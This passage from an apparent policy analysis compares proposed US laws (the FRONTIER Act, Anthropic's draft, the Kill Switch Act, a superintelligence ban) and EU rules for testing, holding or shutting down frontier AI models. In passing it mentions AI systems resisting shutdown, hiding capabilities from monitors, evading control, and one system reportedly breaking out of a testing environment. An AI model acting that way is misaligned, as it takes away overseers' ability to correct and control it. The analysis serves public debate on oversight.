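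2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, and it has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in court as arbitrary or unlawful. Until then, a court can hear only constitutional claims.

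The developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether Commerce had its facts right. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

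Section 8(l) would make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed it. The rule would cover many of the informal holds of summer 2026, but perhaps not the export control letter to Anthropic. Commerce could say it acted because a foreign intelligence service might get the model, which isn't quite the same ground as an imminent catastrophic risk.

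### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. A court order could last 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The draft combines a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, lower than FRONTIER's, with a revenue test of $500 million.

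Safety advocates compared Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it "much weaker" for two main reasons.

Evaluators could certify themselves. They would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer as long as it didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. FRONTIER's licensing rules are meant to prevent this, since an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be poorly protected. But FRONTIER would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence would be their main incentive to verify models honestly.

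The other difference is the court procedure. The two texts set nearly the same harm thresholds and disagree mainly about who decides. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary acts first and a judge later reviews whether the decision was arbitrary. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce must convince a judge before it can act, and the judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge must also consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of releasing the model.

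The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable on a Friday afternoon helps explain the draft, because a rule that made Commerce go to court first would have prevented it. Such a rule would also fit better with the constitutional limits on stopping speech in advance. But Commerce would need good evidence to win, and much of it would come from evaluators whom the developer might be paying.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text puts the company's published policy framework into legal language and doesn't include everything Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company offering a weak text as a starting point must be fairly comfortable with a weak law. Cimino also promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

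California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The laws give no federal agency any power, and both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would override much of them.

### Acting after an incident, or banning the technology

The Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to shut a system down only after finding that an incident had occurred. Qualifying incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding a capability from its monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. The department could subpoena documents and testimony, and inspect a company's premises to check that it had obeyed an order.

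The Act would not create a power to order tests, and it excludes incidents that happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a sealed test, but it is harder to apply to a model that escapes from one. When the sponsors announced FRONTIER in July, Representative Erin Houchin referred to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Lawyers could dispute whether that incident happened inside or outside a test.

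A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

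The bill would stop work on a model long before release, so it is broader than any hold on release. But officials would still need tests to enforce it, because its definition of superintelligence includes a system that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some current models arguably do that already, and an agency would have to measure what they can do to settle the question.

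| Proposal | Information demand | Test order | Access order | Release hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | No, the department does the testing | Yes, including the weights | Until the developer complies |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Partly, through extra assessments of the largest developers | For licensed private evaluators | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, including evaluators' warnings | Evaluations by registered private organisations | For those evaluators | Only if a court agrees |
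| Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | Inspection after an order | Only after an incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Monitoring of frontier systems | Left to the new agency's review process | Left to the same process | Yes, a pause on development |

None of these proposals clearly combines a government test before release with a deadline for finishing it.

### Arguments over a mandate

A week after the government shut down Fable, the Institute for Law & AI argued for legislation in a discussion of the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan that led to FRONTIER. The institute called the draft the first serious attempt to handle the national security risks of frontier models in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way", but thought Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. The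 draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, whereas FRONTIER's restriction has no end date.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to support mandatory testing gradually. In 2025 he urged Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks, Biometric Update reported. In June 2026, two days before the Fable letter, his company called for compulsory independent testing and a legal power to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). Voluntary testing depends on every developer staying willing to take part, even when it is rushing to catch up with competitors.

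The most common objection is delay, which OpenAI raised in June over the limited launch of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI has also proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, with a deadline after which the developer could launch even if CAISI hadn't finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that CAISI's capacity would limit the effectiveness of such a rule, and notes that the evaluator couldn't block a release anyway. Capacity is a serious problem for CAISI, which has $10 million a year. A few launches in the same month could occupy all its staff, and the deadlines would pass before the tests were finished.

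Critics of the 2026 framework, including the Federation of American Scientists, also worry about secrecy, which a statute wouldn't automatically fix. The Risk Evaluation Act allows classified testing and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. FRONTIER does better because it would require developers to publish their assessments and Commerce to publish its final orders, with sensitive parts removed. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. But Commerce wouldn't have to publish provisional orders, so the public might not learn why a launch was delayed 45 days.

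The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. Written findings and a hearing would help a company if officials unfairly held back its model, but FRONTIER gives competitors and the public no way to challenge a Secretary who ignored a dangerous model from a friendly company.

Tests can also miss dangers. The long testing of Fable's safeguards before its release missed the gap that Amazon's researchers found. The Risk Evaluation Act would partly address this by requiring the Energy Secretary to update the plan for a permanent system at least once a year with lessons from the tests. A test that misses some dangers can still find others, so weak science is a better argument against certifying models as safe than against testing them.

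### The European Union's version

European Union law already covers some of this. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has asked for aren't enough, or to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

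The request must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The Risk Evaluation Act's minimum fine of $1 million a day would take 600 days to reach that amount.

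The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties on developers. They include the power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

In practice, Article 92 works mainly after release. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce the risks, and notify the Commission when a model reaches, or is going to reach, the computing threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission may therefore know about a model before it goes on sale, but the developer can launch it without approval and without waiting for the AI Office to evaluate it. An American developer that sells in Europe could face a compulsory European test of a model that no American agency had clear power to test, though probably after customers in both places had started using it.

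### Clauses a workable law would need

A law meant to cover developers that refuse to cooperate with CAISI should apply based on something officials can establish without testing the model, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Congress fixed a similar problem in chemical regulation when it stopped requiring regulators to find a risk before they could order the tests that would reveal it. The agency should be able to lower the threshold for coverage as well as raise it, and the law shouldn't exempt a company just because its revenue is still small.

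A bill should also name separately an agency's powers to specify tests, to use the model directly or through a qualified evaluator, and to get a version with reduced safeguards. None of the three bills in the first table expressly requires developers to provide such a version, though developers have often given one to CAISI voluntarily. Testing should normally take place on the developer's own computers, and an agency should need a special justification to take the model's weights.

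Timing is the hardest part to draft. The developer should have to give notice before a planned launch, including a launch to selected partners. The testing period should start when the agency gets working access, so that the developer can't use up the time by stalling. A period of 30 or 45 days would be defensible. The developer could release the model when the period ended unless the government persuaded a court to extend the hold. Like Anthropic's draft, this would involve a judge, but the hearing would come after the test, when there would be some evidence to discuss.

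A deadline like that is useful only if the testers can meet it. Congress would have to fund staff and computing, either directly or by charging developers for the tests, and let the agency bring in licensed evaluators when developers submitted several models at once. FRONTIER includes a registration fee for large developers, but the money would cover only the cost of running the register.

The confidentiality rules should cover the model and the results, limit what other agencies may do with them, and punish officials who leak them. The agency should still have to disclose some information, such as which models it tested, which dangers it looked for and whether it asked for a delay, without revealing the test questions. It should give comparable models comparable tests and explain in writing when it doesn't. A tester with a fixed term would find it easier to report a bad result about a company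 the White House liked.

Fines should rise with revenue, as they do in Europe, because a leading developer might treat $1 million a day as a cost of launching on time. The law should also include a version of FRONTIER's exclusivity clause that also covers requests backed by the threat of export controls. Without it, officials who found the new procedure too slow could go back to making informal requests by phone.
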